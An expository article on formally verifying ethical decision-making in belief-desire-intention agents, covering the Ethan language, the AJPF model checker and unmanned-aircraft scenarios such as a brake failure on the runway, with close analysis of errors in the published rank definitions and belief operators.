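# Formal verification of ethical reasoning in autonomous systems with temporal logic and belief operators

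## Agents with beliefs, temporal logic and model checking

Formal verification of ethical reasoning is an area of computer science that uses mathematical logic to check how a program weighs ethical considerations before it acts. It applies to autonomous systems, such as unmanned aircraft, robots and smart homes, which decide for themselves what to do and when to do it. In particular, it applies to systems whose decisions come from a program with explicitly stored beliefs and rules. For an aircraft, the central problem is how to show, before it flies, that its software will break a rule only when every alternative is worse.

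The question arises from certification, in which a regulator decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to operate. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, gives the example of an ethical requirement that an unmanned aircraft will "never choose to do something dangerous unless it has no other option". Nobody has to prove this of a human pilot, because regulators assume that pilots mean well and will disregard the Rules of the Air, the legal code for flight, if lives depend on it. Regulators don't make the same assumption about software, but engineers can read its code. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) argues that this allows a wider analysis than a standard safety case, because an assessor can inspect a program's intentions but has to take a pilot's on trust. How regulators should use such evidence is unsettled. *Towards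 a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, describes regulators as still grappling with how to certify an autonomous unmanned aircraft for civilian airspace.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Many machines behave acceptably without reasoning about ethics. The philosopher James Moor drew the usual distinction between these machines and those that do reason about it. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) calls a machine an "implicit ethical agent" if its designers built ethical considerations into how it works, typically as safety or security features. His examples are cockpit devices that warn of the ground or of another plane on a collision path, and cash machines that check a customer's funds and cap daily withdrawals. An "explicit ethical agent" applies general principles to various situations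 and can work out what to do when the principles conflict. Moor also names a weaker class, machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The strongest class is full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will as adult humans do.

An engineer can verify a collision warning, for instance by showing that it always sounds when another aircraft comes within a set distance. The designer made the ethical judgement long before the flight, when choosing that distance. The device does not compare harms, so it contains no ethical reasoning to check. An explicit agent compares harms itself when it makes a decision, and it can get the comparison wrong because of a bug or a case that its programmers did not foresee.

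Dennis and Slavkovik hold in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that implicit agents are clearly better than explicit ones where they are possible, because evaluators can assess an implicit agent's moral choices during construction. Explicit reasoning is necessary when the setting is too complex or unpredictable for such assessment. In their account, the aircraft agent's normal operation is ethical by default, and it reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances.

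The border between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not sharp. Moor allows that the difference may sometimes be "only a matter of degree", and Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, put the aircraft work on the implicit side. They count an agent as explicit only if nobody can guarantee in advance that it will choose an ethical action, because a machine whose compliance is fully predictable has no autonomy over whether it complies. A successful proof that an agent always complies would therefore make the agent implicit. For explicit agents, they would instead ask for a guarantee that certain considerations always enter the decision. Moor's criterion concerns how the program arrives at its choice. By that criterion the aircraft agent is explicit because it consults a stored ranking of ethical concerns, but only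 thinly so because people supply the ranking from outside. The practical task is much the same under either label, as long as the comparison of harms happens in code that a checker can analyse.

### BDI agents

Neural networks and complex control systems can act autonomously, but the reasons for their actions are often opaque. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore work with rational agents, programs that have explicit reasons for their choices and should be able to explain them. The predominant design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which chooses actions based on explicit stores of beliefs, goals (desires) and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or false. Goals are the agent's aims, and intentions are the aims it is actively pursuing, each with a stack of steps still to carry out.

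The programmer also supplies plans. In Gwendolen, the programming language on which the Liverpool researchers based their aircraft agents, a plan has the form

`trigger : guard ← body`

The trigger is an event, usually the arrival of a new belief or goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's current state, and the plan is available only if the guard is true. The body lists the steps to take. A plan for getting a meal, adapted from *Verifying autonomous systems*, shows the pattern:

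`eat : has_money, not has_food ← go_to_shop, buy_food, go_home, eat, +eaten`

If the agent acquires the goal of eating, and believes that it has money and no food, it can adopt this plan. Going to the shop and going home are new goals that need their own plans. Buying and eating are actions it delegates to other parts of the system. The last step adds the belief that it has eaten. An agent without money would have to find another plan or fail.

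A BDI agent repeats a cycle in which it turns sensor reports and messages into beliefs, selects an intention and, if necessary, a plan for it, and carries out the next step. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is cruising when its sensor detects another aircraft head-on. The report becomes a belief, which triggers a plan whose guard requires the aircraft to be in its cruising phase. The body of the plan changes the recorded phase from cruising to avoidance and adds the goal of avoiding a collision. On a later cycle, this goal triggers a second plan, which requests a route to the right, waits for it, and passes it on for execution. When the sensor no longer reports the other aircraft, the agent drops the belief and counts the goal as achieved.

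### The hybrid design

In this example, a BDI agent forms the top layer of a hybrid architecture. It makes the high-level decisions, and conventional controllers carry them out. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot flies there, and the agent steps in again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens. Below the autopilot are the sensors, engines and control surfaces, including the rudder, which the agent never controls directly.

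Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose the same separation for a wheeled rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. A BDI agent would choose the next waypoint, and machine learning would do narrower jobs such as classifying camera images. The rover is a worked example that they did not build.

The separation makes exhaustive checking feasible. A controller deals with continuous quantities such as speed and heading, so the number of situations it can encounter is huge and possibly infinite. The agent rarely receives these values. It mostly receives yes-or-no alerts, such as whether the fuel has fallen below a threshold, so it can be in only a limited number of states. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore reserve formal verification for the agent. They recommend mathematical analysis and simulation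 for the controllers, and tests in real environments for the hardware.

### States, runs and temporal operators

A state is a snapshot of the agent and its environment at one moment. A run is one complete sequence of states that they can pass through. As a toy example, take an aircraft with three states and the following possible steps:

- from *cruise*, it stays in *cruise* or goes to *alert* (an intruder has appeared);
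- from *alert*, it goes to *turn*;
- from *turn*, it stays in *turn* or goes back to *cruise*.

Every run begins in *cruise* and continues forever. There are infinitely many runs, because the aircraft can stay in *cruise* or *turn* for any number of steps, but all are made up of three states and five possible steps.

Temporal logic is a language for statements about runs. Its two main operators here are □, "always", which means true at every moment from now on, and ◇, "eventually", which means true now or at some later moment. The formula

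□(*alert* → ◇*turn*)

means that whenever an alert occurs, the aircraft is turning then or later. It holds on every run, because the only step out of *alert* leads to *turn*. On a run without any alert the formula has nothing to require, and it counts as true. Compare

□(*turn* → ◇*cruise*)

which means that every turn is followed sooner or later by a return to cruising. This one fails. The run *cruise*, *alert*, *turn*, *turn*, *turn* and so on without end satisfies all the rules of the model, and after the alert the aircraft never cruises again.

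An engineer could respond to this failure by changing the agent, for example by adding another plan for an intruder that will not go away. Alternatively, the engineer could state the assumption that every intruder eventually leaves, and claim the property only under that assumption.

Properties of BDI agents add a belief operator. B(*a*, *p*) is true when agent *a*'s belief base, the set of facts that it currently stores, contains *p* or yields it by the agent's own rules. One of the Rules of the Air forbids an aircraft to taxi without permission, and as a property of an agent called *uav* it becomes

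□(B(*uav*, *taxiing*) → B(*uav*, *taxiClearanceGiven*))

or, in words: at every moment, if the agent believes that it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance.

### Model checking, testing and proof

Model checking automatically searches all runs of a model for one that violates a property. If the search finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample, like the endless turn above. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for the model. A model with finitely many states can be checked even if it has infinitely many runs, because a run that never ends must return to a state it has already visited, and the checker can detect the loop.

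Testing covers only the runs that somebody tries. *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of tutorial slides by Fisher and Dennis, uses a small program that picks a number from 1 to 4 at random and then moves it one step at a time until it reaches 2. The property ◇(*x* = 2) holds from all four starting points. If a coding error left the program stuck whenever it started at 1, ten test runs would miss the fault about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰), while a model checker would follow all four starts and report the bad one. No test, however long, can detect some failures. A tester who watches an aircraft turn for an hour cannot tell whether it would have resumed cruising a minute later.

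In deductive proof, the engineer describes the system by a logical formula *S* and the requirement by a formula *R*, then derives *S* → *R* by rules of inference, usually with software to help. This does not require enumerating the runs, so it can handle systems with infinitely many states, but a failed proof attempt may not produce a counterexample. Deductive proof can also be combined with model checking. In a satellite example, Fisher, Dennis and Webster suppose that control engineers have separately proved that a path-planning algorithm brings the satellite to its intended path, and they assume this result when checking the agent. Their attempt to verify that the satellite would always return to its path under suitable conditions failed and exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere arrived during a recovery, and the satellite tried to go to two places at once.

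In ordinary model checking, an engineer first writes a simplified description of the program for the checker to search, and any discrepancy between the description and the program weakens the result. Program model checking searches the executable program itself. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for BDI agents, and Luckcuck and colleagues see the benefit of the approach as checking the code the agent will run in operation. AJPF is slower than checkers that work on a separate model. Fisher and Dennis say its verifications typically take minutes or hours, while those checkers take seconds.

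### From the Rules of the Air to ethical choices

Most of this work began at the University of Liverpool, where Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and others extended Java PathFinder, a checker for Java programs, to agent languages. The group used unmanned aircraft as a practical case. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues first modelled a basic aircraft controller in PROMELA and used the model checker SPIN to check it against a selection of the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air. Fisher and Dennis describe a 36-plan BDI agent that taxis, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands. The group checked this agent against similar rules.

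Fisher and Dennis point out that the rules themselves are ambiguous and may conflict. An aircraft that meets another head-on must turn right, but an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. Fisher and Dennis also describe a case that the rules they had checked do not cover, in which a failing aircraft is bound to crash but still has some control and can come down on a school, a field full of animals or a road.

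In 2013 the Liverpool group, with Marija Slavkovik, moved from legal rules to ethical choices. For normal flight, Dennis and colleagues kept the plans that complied with the Rules of the Air. If none of these applied, or the agent had tried them without success, it asked a separate planner for alternatives and chose among them using an ethical policy, which ranked concerns by how serious it is to violate each. The group then used AJPF to check, for one scenario, that the agent never chose a plan when a less unethical one was available. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed the work in a 2016 journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*.

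## Encoding ethical concerns and ranking plans

The ethical policy of the 2013 aircraft agent ranks a short list of harms to avoid, which Dennis and colleagues call ethical concerns. Dennis and Slavkovik trace this design to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued that no absolute moral theory was possible. He instead proposed a set of "prima facie duties", including keeping faith, not injuring others and preventing harm, each of which a person should follow whenever possible. Ethan, the programming language the group built for the aircraft agent, treats ethical concerns much like these duties.

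### Formal and substantive concerns

A concern such as "do not harm people" applies to an aircraft anywhere, but a program can't act on it without information about what would harm people at that moment. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Dennis and colleagues therefore separate formal concerns, which are abstract and apply in many situations, from substantive concerns, which name a concrete outcome that would breach a formal concern in a particular context. In their prototype, each phase of flight, such as taxiing, take-off or landing, is a context.

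They assume a civilian aircraft and start from four formal concerns, here with the gravest first:

- do not harm people;
- do not harm animals;
- do not damage the aircraft itself;
- do not damage property.

A substantive concern has the form

E(*c*, *φ*, *i*)

where *c* is the context, *φ* is the outcome that would breach a formal concern in that context, and *i* is a rank, a whole number from 1 upwards. A larger rank means a graver violation. If *φ*₁ to *φ*₄ are the outcomes that would breach the four formal concerns, in the order above, the policy for context *c* is E(*c*, *φ*₁, 4), E(*c*, *φ*₂, 3), E(*c*, *φ*₃, 2), E(*c*, *φ*₄, 1).

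The 2016 article changed the notation, and Dennis and Fisher (2024) repeat its definitions in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. E*φ* now means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow ¬*φ*, the negation of *φ*, so *φ* stands for the state to preserve. In the 2013 definition, it stood for the harm. The order is also reversed, so the "greater" of two principles is the one that is less unethical to violate. Two principles may also be equally grave. Every policy includes a dummy principle, *φ*₀, which is always true, and any real violation counts as strictly worse than that baseline. The underlying idea is the same as before, but with two opposite conventions in use, it is easy to write a policy with its ranking reversed.

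The scheme assumes that the agent is in only one context at a time and that its designers know all the contexts in advance. Dennis and colleagues considered relaxing both assumptions. Suppose two contexts overlap, and one ranks *φ*₂ above *φ*₁ while the other ranks *φ*₃ above *φ*₁. The agent then cannot tell whether *φ*₂ is graver than *φ*₃, so it cannot choose between a plan that violates one and a plan that violates the other. They suggested that an agent in an unforeseen context could send its formal concerns to a second agent representing the new surroundings, which would send back the outcomes that violate those concerns there. They left both extensions to future work.

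The policy also ignores how severe or how likely a violation is. A plan that might bruise one person counts the same as one that might kill twenty, because each violates "do not collide with people" once, and a remote risk counts the same as a near certainty. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, list this among the field's open problems. They say researchers do not yet understand what makes a suitable concern, or how far designers should annotate concerns with severity and uncertainty. One of their examples is Ethan, which treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate concerns although both are about safety.

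### Soft constraints

Dennis and Fisher say that the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine is usually credited to Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech, who designed an ethical governor for autonomous weapons. An ethical governor is a component that assesses proposed actions and filters or ranks them on ethical grounds. Arkin's governor intercepts any command that involves lethal force, gathers evidence about the situation, and vetoes the command if it breaches any of a set of prohibitions and obligations. Otherwise, it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

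Dennis and colleagues cite Matteo Turilli's argument for treating ethical rules as prohibitions of this kind. People can disregard an ethical rule and be punished, but punishment has no effect on a machine, so its rules have to block the action beforehand.

A veto makes sense for a weapon, which can hold its fire, but an aircraft whose brakes have failed would keep rolling forward if a governor rejected every plan. Dennis and colleagues therefore made ethical concerns soft constraints, which the agent may violate under certain conditions. Their governor is part of the agent's own plan selection, and it ranks the available plans instead of vetoing them.

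The ranking resembles contrary-to-duty obligations in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. These are duties that arise only when someone has neglected another duty. For example, a person should not be late, but someone who is late should apologise. In Ethan, however, each ethical concern applies whether or not a plan violates another. The aircraft should avoid hitting people and runway lights, and a plan in which it hits both violates both concerns.

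### The plan order

Dennis and colleagues want the agent to favour plans that violate the fewest concerns, "both in number and in gravity". These two aims can conflict, and gravity takes priority. To compare two plans, start at the highest rank and count how many concerns of that rank each plan violates. If the counts differ, the plan with fewer violations is more ethical. If they are equal, go down one rank and count again. Two plans with equal counts at every rank are equally ethical. In symbols, let *n*(*p*, *k*) be the number of concerns of rank *k* that plan *p* violates. Then *p*₁ is more ethical than *p*₂ if

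*n*(*p*₁, *k*) < *n*(*p*₂, *k*)

at the highest rank *k* where the two counts differ.

In the group's low-fuel scenario, the agent chooses a landing site by comparing the ranks of the ethical concerns that each plan violates. A plan that violates concerns of ranks 4 and 2 is more ethical than one that violates concerns of ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, because both plans have one violation at rank 4 but only the second has one at rank 3.

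Under this rule, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a single graver one. With the four formal concerns above, the agent would harm animals, wreck itself and destroy property rather than take any recorded risk of harming a person. By contrast, GenEth, Michael and Susan Anderson's system, learns from the judgements of professional ethicists, scores each option on each ethical feature and can trade one feature against another. In an example from Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey, such a principle might allow a significant loss of privacy to avoid slightly reducing a patient's safety. Other systems, including the smart home discussed later, use utilities or Kantian rules. A fixed order of ranks is cruder than any trade-off, but it is easy for a person to read and for a checker to test.

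The definition printed in the 2013 paper does not quite give this order. It has two conditions, and *p*₁ is more ethical than *p*₂ if either is true. With *S*₁ and *S*₂ for the sets of concerns that the plans violate, they amount to:

1. *S*₂ contains a concern with a higher rank than every concern in *S*₂.
2. *S*₁ contains fewer concerns of some rank *i* than *S*₂ does, and for each concern in *S*₁ with a rank above *i*, there is exactly one concern in *S*₂ of the same rank.

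Condition 1 compares the violations of *p*₂ with themselves. Taken literally, it is never true, because no concern outranks itself. Reading it as "every *other* concern in *S*₂" is worse, because the condition would then not depend on *p*₁. Under that reading, a plan with one violation of rank 5 would count as more ethical than a plan with one violation of rank 1.

The second *S*₂ should almost certainly be *S*₁, so that the condition is that *p*₂ violates some concern graver than any that *p*₁ violates. Later descriptions of the 2016 article's system fit this reading. Dennis and Slavkovik describe a policy of violating lower-priority concerns rather than higher-priority ones and, where the priority is the same, choosing the plan with the fewest violations. Dennis and Fisher, in 2024, again describe the order as favouring plans with the fewest and least grave violations.

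The misprint matters little, because condition 2 already covers the corrected condition 1. For example, if *p*₂ violates a concern of rank 4 and *p*₁ violates nothing above rank 3, then *p*₁ has fewer violations at rank 4 (none) and no graver ones to match, so condition 2 also holds.

However, condition 2 has its own flaw when several concerns share a rank. Suppose *p*₁ violates two concerns of rank 4, and *p*₂ violates one of rank 4 and one of rank 3. Condition 2 makes *p*₁ more ethical, because *p*₁ has fewer violations at rank 3 and for each of its rank-4 concerns there is exactly one rank-4 concern in *S*₂. But it also makes *p*₂ more ethical, because *p*₂ has fewer violations at rank 4. The contradiction disappears if the condition is read as requiring the graver concerns to pair off one to one, which gives the order described at the start.

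When concerns share a rank, a later summary of the rule can also give a different answer from counting violations rank by rank. In Dennis's lecture slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, the agent ignores the concerns that both plans violate and compares the worst of the rest. If these are equally bad, the plan with more violations is worse. The two rules agree when every concern has its own rank. But suppose two plans violate different concerns of rank 4, and the first also violates two concerns of rank 1, while the second also violates one of rank 3. Counting rank by rank favours the first plan, because it has no violation at rank 3. The rule in the slides favours the second, because it has two violations instead of three. Anyone who wants to prove that an agent follows the order must first decide which rule defines it.

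### The Ethan language

Ethan extends Gwendolen, the BDI language described in the previous section, and an Ethan agent normally works like any Gwendolen agent. Dennis and colleagues added four features for cases where its ordinary plans fail. The agent stores its substantive concerns, each with a rank and a guard that specifies the context. It records the plans it has used for each goal and doesn't reuse a plan for the same goal. When it runs out of plans, it requests more from an external planner. When several plans are available, it picks the most ethical one according to the plan order.

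The request to the planner contains the current goal and the concerns relevant to the situation. The planner returns new plans, each annotated with the concerns it risks violating. The agent adds these plans to its library and selects the best one. If that plan fails, the agent excludes it and selects the best remaining plan. In the intruder scenario, in which another aircraft keeps matching the agent's evasive turns, the agent works through two of the planner's plans in this way.

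The planner never receives the ranks. Dennis and colleagues considered sending it the whole policy and having it return only the most ethical plan, but they preferred to keep the policy private. Their choice also keeps the comparison of harms inside the agent, where a model checker can examine it. By contrast, *Principles2Plan* (2025) presents a tool in which the planner takes account of ethical rules while it builds the plan. The tool is meant for ethics researchers and experts in sensitive domains. A language model turns general ethical principles into specific rules, users correct and prioritise them, and the language model converts them into code for an automated planner. The user then sees the resulting plan next to the one that the same planner makes without the rules.

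For the Ethan prototype, Dennis and colleagues wrote "hard-coded pseudo-planners" instead of a general planner. Each handled one scenario and returned a fixed set of plans that were already annotated. The prototype therefore shows what an agent does with correct annotations, but not how a real planner would work out that a route endangers someone. An agent of this design cannot detect a missing annotation. If the planner overlooks a person in a field, the agent will rank a landing there as harmless. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher found the same gap in the published case studies, which either used very simple methods to assess the situation or supplied the assessment ready-made.

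The language remained in use after the prototype. The MCAPL Project's public software distribution, *mcapl/mcapl*, includes a variant called Ethical Gwendolen, and Dennis and Fisher's textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* has a chapter on ethical decision-making with Ethan code.

### Brake failure on the runway

Dennis and colleagues developed three scenarios with help from a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the first, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead of it. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the manoeuvring area on the right.

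Before the brakes fail, the agent polls the vehicle's sensors, requests a normal take-off route and prepares to follow it. Its plans for these later steps all have a guard requiring that "all is well", which a rule in the program defines as the agent not believing that the brakes have failed completely. Once the agent acquires that belief, the guards become false and it has no plan left for completing its mission. It then requests new plans from the planner and receives three: turn left, turn right or continue straight.

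The context is the line-up phase, with four substantive concerns. In the text of the paper, their ranks are:

- do not damage own aircraft: 1;
- do not collide with airport hardware: 2;
- do not collide with people: 3;
- do not collide with manned aircraft: 4.

The code listing for the same scenario reverses these ranks, from 4 for the agent's own aircraft to 1 for the manned aircraft. The table shows what each version implies.

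| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | own aircraft, people | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Continue straight on | manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |
| **Choice under the plan order** | | **turn left** | **continue straight on** |

Under the ranks given in the text, going straight on is the worst plan because only it violates a concern of rank 4. Turning right is the next worst because it violates a concern of rank 3. The agent therefore turns left, which risks the runway lights and its own airframe but no people. An agent that only counted violations would have gone straight on and hit the manned aircraft, because that plan violates one concern and turning left violates two.

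With the ranks in the listing, the same plan order sends the unmanned aircraft straight at the manned one to avoid minor damage to itself and some lights. The ranks are probably a mistake made in preparing the listing. Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, and Dennis gives the same result in her slides. Their listing for the intruder scenario uses larger numbers for graver concerns, as the definition requires. Whoever wrote the brake-failure listing may have treated 1 as the top priority, as people often do.

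A smaller inconsistency is that the formal policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the brake-failure ranks put damage to the aircraft below damage to airport hardware. The paper calls a substantive policy a refinement of the formal one, so the two orderings should agree. Swapping the two ranks would not change the choice of plan here, because turning left would still be the only plan with nothing above rank 2.

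Other small changes would matter more, because they could change whose life the agent puts at risk. Suppose an obstacle made it impossible to turn left. With the ranks in the text, the agent would turn right, towards the staff member, because a collision with people has rank 3 and a collision with a manned aircraft has rank 4. If the designers had given both collisions rank 3, because there are people in the manned aircraft too, the rank-3 violations would cancel out and the next difference would be the possible damage to the agent's own aircraft. The agent would then go straight on, towards the manned aircraft.

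*Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building verifiable ethical properties into AI development, says the group showed that an agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". An agent with the reversed ranks would also fit that description, and a proof that it follows its stored policy would still succeed. To expose the error, an engineer would have to state the expected outcome separately, for instance by requiring the aircraft to turn left in this scenario. Dennis and Fisher (2024) treat such scenario checks as a separate category of property, meant to establish that the designers have chosen the right ethical rules.

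## What "the agent believes" means in a property

To check an Ethan agent, an engineer must write the requirement as a formula that AJPF can evaluate. Most of these formulas contain the belief operator B, which is narrower than belief in the everyday sense. B(*a*, *p*) tests the data that agent *a* currently stores. The result does not depend on whether *p* is true, or on what a reasonable person would conclude from the same data.

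### The property language

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, define AJPF's property language as linear temporal logic, the logic of □ and ◇ over runs, with five extra operators for agents. Its grammar is

`φ ::= B(a, f) | G(a, f) | I(a, f) | A(a, f) | P(f) | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ | φ U φ | φ R φ`

The bars separate the forms that a property φ can take. The letter *a* names an agent, and *f* is a single fact without variables or logical connectives, such as *human(5, 5)* for a person in square (5, 5) of a grid. The five agent operators have these meanings:

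- B(*a*, *f*): *f* follows from *a*'s beliefs;
- G(*a*, *f*): *f* is one of *a*'s goals;
- I(*a*, *f*): *f* is one of *a*'s goals, and *a* has selected a plan to achieve it;
- A(*a*, *f*): the last action that changed the environment was *f*, and *a* took it;
- P(*f*): *f* is a percept, a fact that holds in the environment.

During a check, the environment is a program that stands in for the world, so P gives the truth only as far as that program represents the world. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) adds a sixth operator for an action that the agent intends to take, meaning a pending step in one of its intentions.

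The temporal part rests on U, "until". The formula φ U ψ means that ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every moment before that. ◇φ is short for *true* U φ, and □φ is short for ¬◇¬φ. The remaining operator, R or "release", is the counterpart of U under negation, and with it an engineer can rewrite any formula so that "not" appears only in front of the agent operators. AJPF's property files require this. The manual's first example, that a medic agent never believes *bad*, appears in the file as

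`[] (~B(medic, bad))`

where `[]` stands for □ and `~` for "not". In both the 2011 paper and the manual, the printed definition of R has its two arguments in the opposite order from the usual one. This is probably a slip, because Dennis and colleagues describe the temporal operators as standard.

"Always" (□) also has a technical meaning here: it covers only the states at which AJPF tests the property. These checkpoints normally fall between an agent's reasoning cycles, though the designers of each agent language decide where. If an agent added a belief and dropped it between two checkpoints, the check would miss it, whatever the property.

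### When B is true

The formal definition of belief is one line long. In a given state of the system,

B(*a*, *f*) is true if and only if *a* ⊨ *f*

where ⊨ is logical consequence "as implemented by the agent programming language". The definition leaves the substance to each language's interpreter, the program that runs the agent's code. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), which deals with agents that reason about the organisation they belong to, defines B by a query to the agent's mental state. AJPF can also check systems whose agents are written in different languages, so B may have different definitions for different agents in the same formula.

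In Gwendolen, *a* ⊨ *f* means that the belief base contains *f* or the agent's reasoning rules derive it. (The manual has "goal base" in the second half of this definition, presumably by mistake.) The rules follow the style of Prolog, a logic programming language. Each has one conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give an example for a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. Slightly simplified, it is

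`area_empty :- not (square(X, Y), not empty(X, Y))`

where X and Y stand for any coordinates. In words, the area is empty if the robot knows of no square that it has not recorded as empty. Suppose the robot knows of two squares and has stored *empty(1, 1)*. It does not yet believe *area_empty*, because the other square is unaccounted for. When it adds *empty(1, 2)*, the rule succeeds and B(*robot*, *area_empty*) becomes true, although no plan ever wrote *area_empty* into the belief base.

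The "not" in this rule is negation as failure, meaning that the interpreter treats the negation as satisfied if it can't derive the fact. This amounts to a closed-world assumption, in which anything the agent can't derive counts as false. The assumption is sensible for a complete railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but riskier for a robot in a collapsed building. If a square is missing from the robot's beliefs, the rule doesn't check it, and a robot with no beliefs about squares would believe that the area is empty before it had moved. The manual has a similar rule for a robot looking for rubble in three squares. In one exercise, Dennis asks readers to delete one of the squares from the robot's initial beliefs, and the program still runs to completion.

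In a property, ¬B(*a*, *f*) is true whenever B(*a*, *f*) is false. It means only that agent *a* can't derive *f* from what it has stored, not that the agent treats *f* as false.

### Missing beliefs, false beliefs and a faulty sensor

The search robot shows why an engineer needs to distinguish three statements: the robot does not believe *p*, the robot believes that *p* is false, and *p* is false. One of the robot's plans applies when it is on a square, has no belief that a human is there and still has other squares to check. The plan records the square as empty, in effect turning the absence of a belief into a belief, and sends the robot to another square.

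Suppose the robot searches square (2, 3), and *p* is *human(2, 3)*. The table gives four situations that can arise, depending on the sensor.

| Situation | Believes *human(2, 3)* | Believes *empty(2, 3)* | Person there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot has not reached the square | no | no | yes |
| Robot arrives, sensor works | yes | no | yes |
| Sensor has failed, robot has moved on | no | yes | yes |
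| Sensor mistakes a warm pipe for a person | yes | no | no |

¬B(*p*) is true in the first and third rows, and a person is there in both. The third row is the only one where the robot believes that *p* is false. In the fourth row, the robot believes *p* even though *p* is false.

An engineer cannot write B(*robot*, ¬*human(2, 3)*) in the language as defined, because the grammar allows only a plain fact inside B. Engineers usually add a second fact with the opposite meaning, such as *empty(2, 3)*. AJPF does not treat the two facts as opposites, so the program must keep them consistent.

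A belief can be missing for a time even when the sensor works. In a log from the rubble robot, the robot has picked up the rubble but does not yet believe that it is holding it, because the report has arrived but is still waiting as an unprocessed intention.

Fisher and Dennis give a sample property for a searcher of this kind:

□(B(*searcher*, *leave*) → (B(*searcher*, *found*) ∨ B(*searcher*, *area_empty*)))

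The property means that whenever the robot believes it should leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. A robot with a dead sensor can satisfy this property while leaving a survivor behind, because it records every square as empty, derives *area_empty*, and leaves. The property would fail if the robot left with squares still unchecked and nobody found, and the engineer would then find a fault in the program. A property made only of beliefs cannot reveal the dead sensor, because that fault is outside the program.

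Dennis and colleagues accept this limit to keep the check manageable. In their 2018 paper, they propose replacing the global requirement □¬*bad*, that nothing bad ever happens, with the requirement that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. An engineer can check this without a detailed model of the world.

However, they write the new requirement as □B(*agent*, ¬*bad*) and explain it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". That explanation describes □¬B(*agent*, *bad*), the form in the manual's medic example. An agent with an empty belief base satisfies the manual's form, because it doesn't believe *bad*, but it fails their form, because it doesn't believe ¬*bad* either. If a program stored both *bad* and ¬*bad* as beliefs, it would satisfy their form and fail the manual's, so neither formula implies the other.

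### Belief in modal logic

Philosophers and logicians usually define belief differently. In the tradition that Jaakko Hintikka began in 1962, an agent believes *p* if *p* is true in every possible world compatible with its information. For example, a pilot might be able to tell that one of two fuel pumps has failed but not which. The left pump has failed in some of the worlds compatible with her information, and the right pump has failed in the others. She therefore believes that one of the pumps has failed, but she does not believe this about either pump in particular.

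The standard logic of belief on this approach is KD45, named after its four axioms:

- K: an agent that believes *p* and believes *p* → *q* also believes *q*;
- D: an agent never believes both *p* and ¬*p*;
- 4: an agent that believes *p* believes that it believes *p*;
- 5: an agent that does not believe *p* believes that it does not.

A further rule makes the agent believe every theorem of the logic. The agent's beliefs can still be false, because KD45 lacks the axiom that whatever the agent believes is true.

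Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built their BDI logics on this foundation in the early 1990s. In these logics, each possible world is a tree of time that branches towards different futures. An agent has three sets of such worlds, one for its beliefs, one for its goals and one for its intentions. A formula can then express that an agent believes a certain future is possible, or that it intends an outcome only if it believes that outcome can happen.

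The BDI programming languages take their vocabulary from this work, but their programs store lists of facts instead of sets of worlds. Dennis and colleagues note that these languages typically do not implement a full logic of belief. They therefore made AJPF's operators "shallow", which means B behaves like a special predicate that is true or false of an agent and a fact. Anyone who connects a new language to AJPF may supply a richer definition.

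First, the shallow reading lacks closure under logical consequence, which axiom K provides. An aircraft agent that stores *brakes_failed* believes *cannot_stop* only if a programmer has written a rule that derives the second from the first. The agent also can't represent the pilot's belief about the pumps directly. A rule has a single conclusion, so it cannot conclude "left or right", and the programmer would have to invent a fact such as *one_pump_failed*. These limits are a loss for a theory of ideal reasoning but arguably an advantage for checking a program, because the KD45 definition would attribute to the agent conclusions that its code never derives.

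The agent's beliefs are no longer guaranteed to be consistent either. Under axiom D, □B(*agent*, ¬*bad*) would imply □¬B(*agent*, *bad*), so the mix-up in the 2018 paper would at least err towards the stronger claim. When beliefs are stored facts, the implication holds only if the program prevents contradictions, which the engineer has to check separately.

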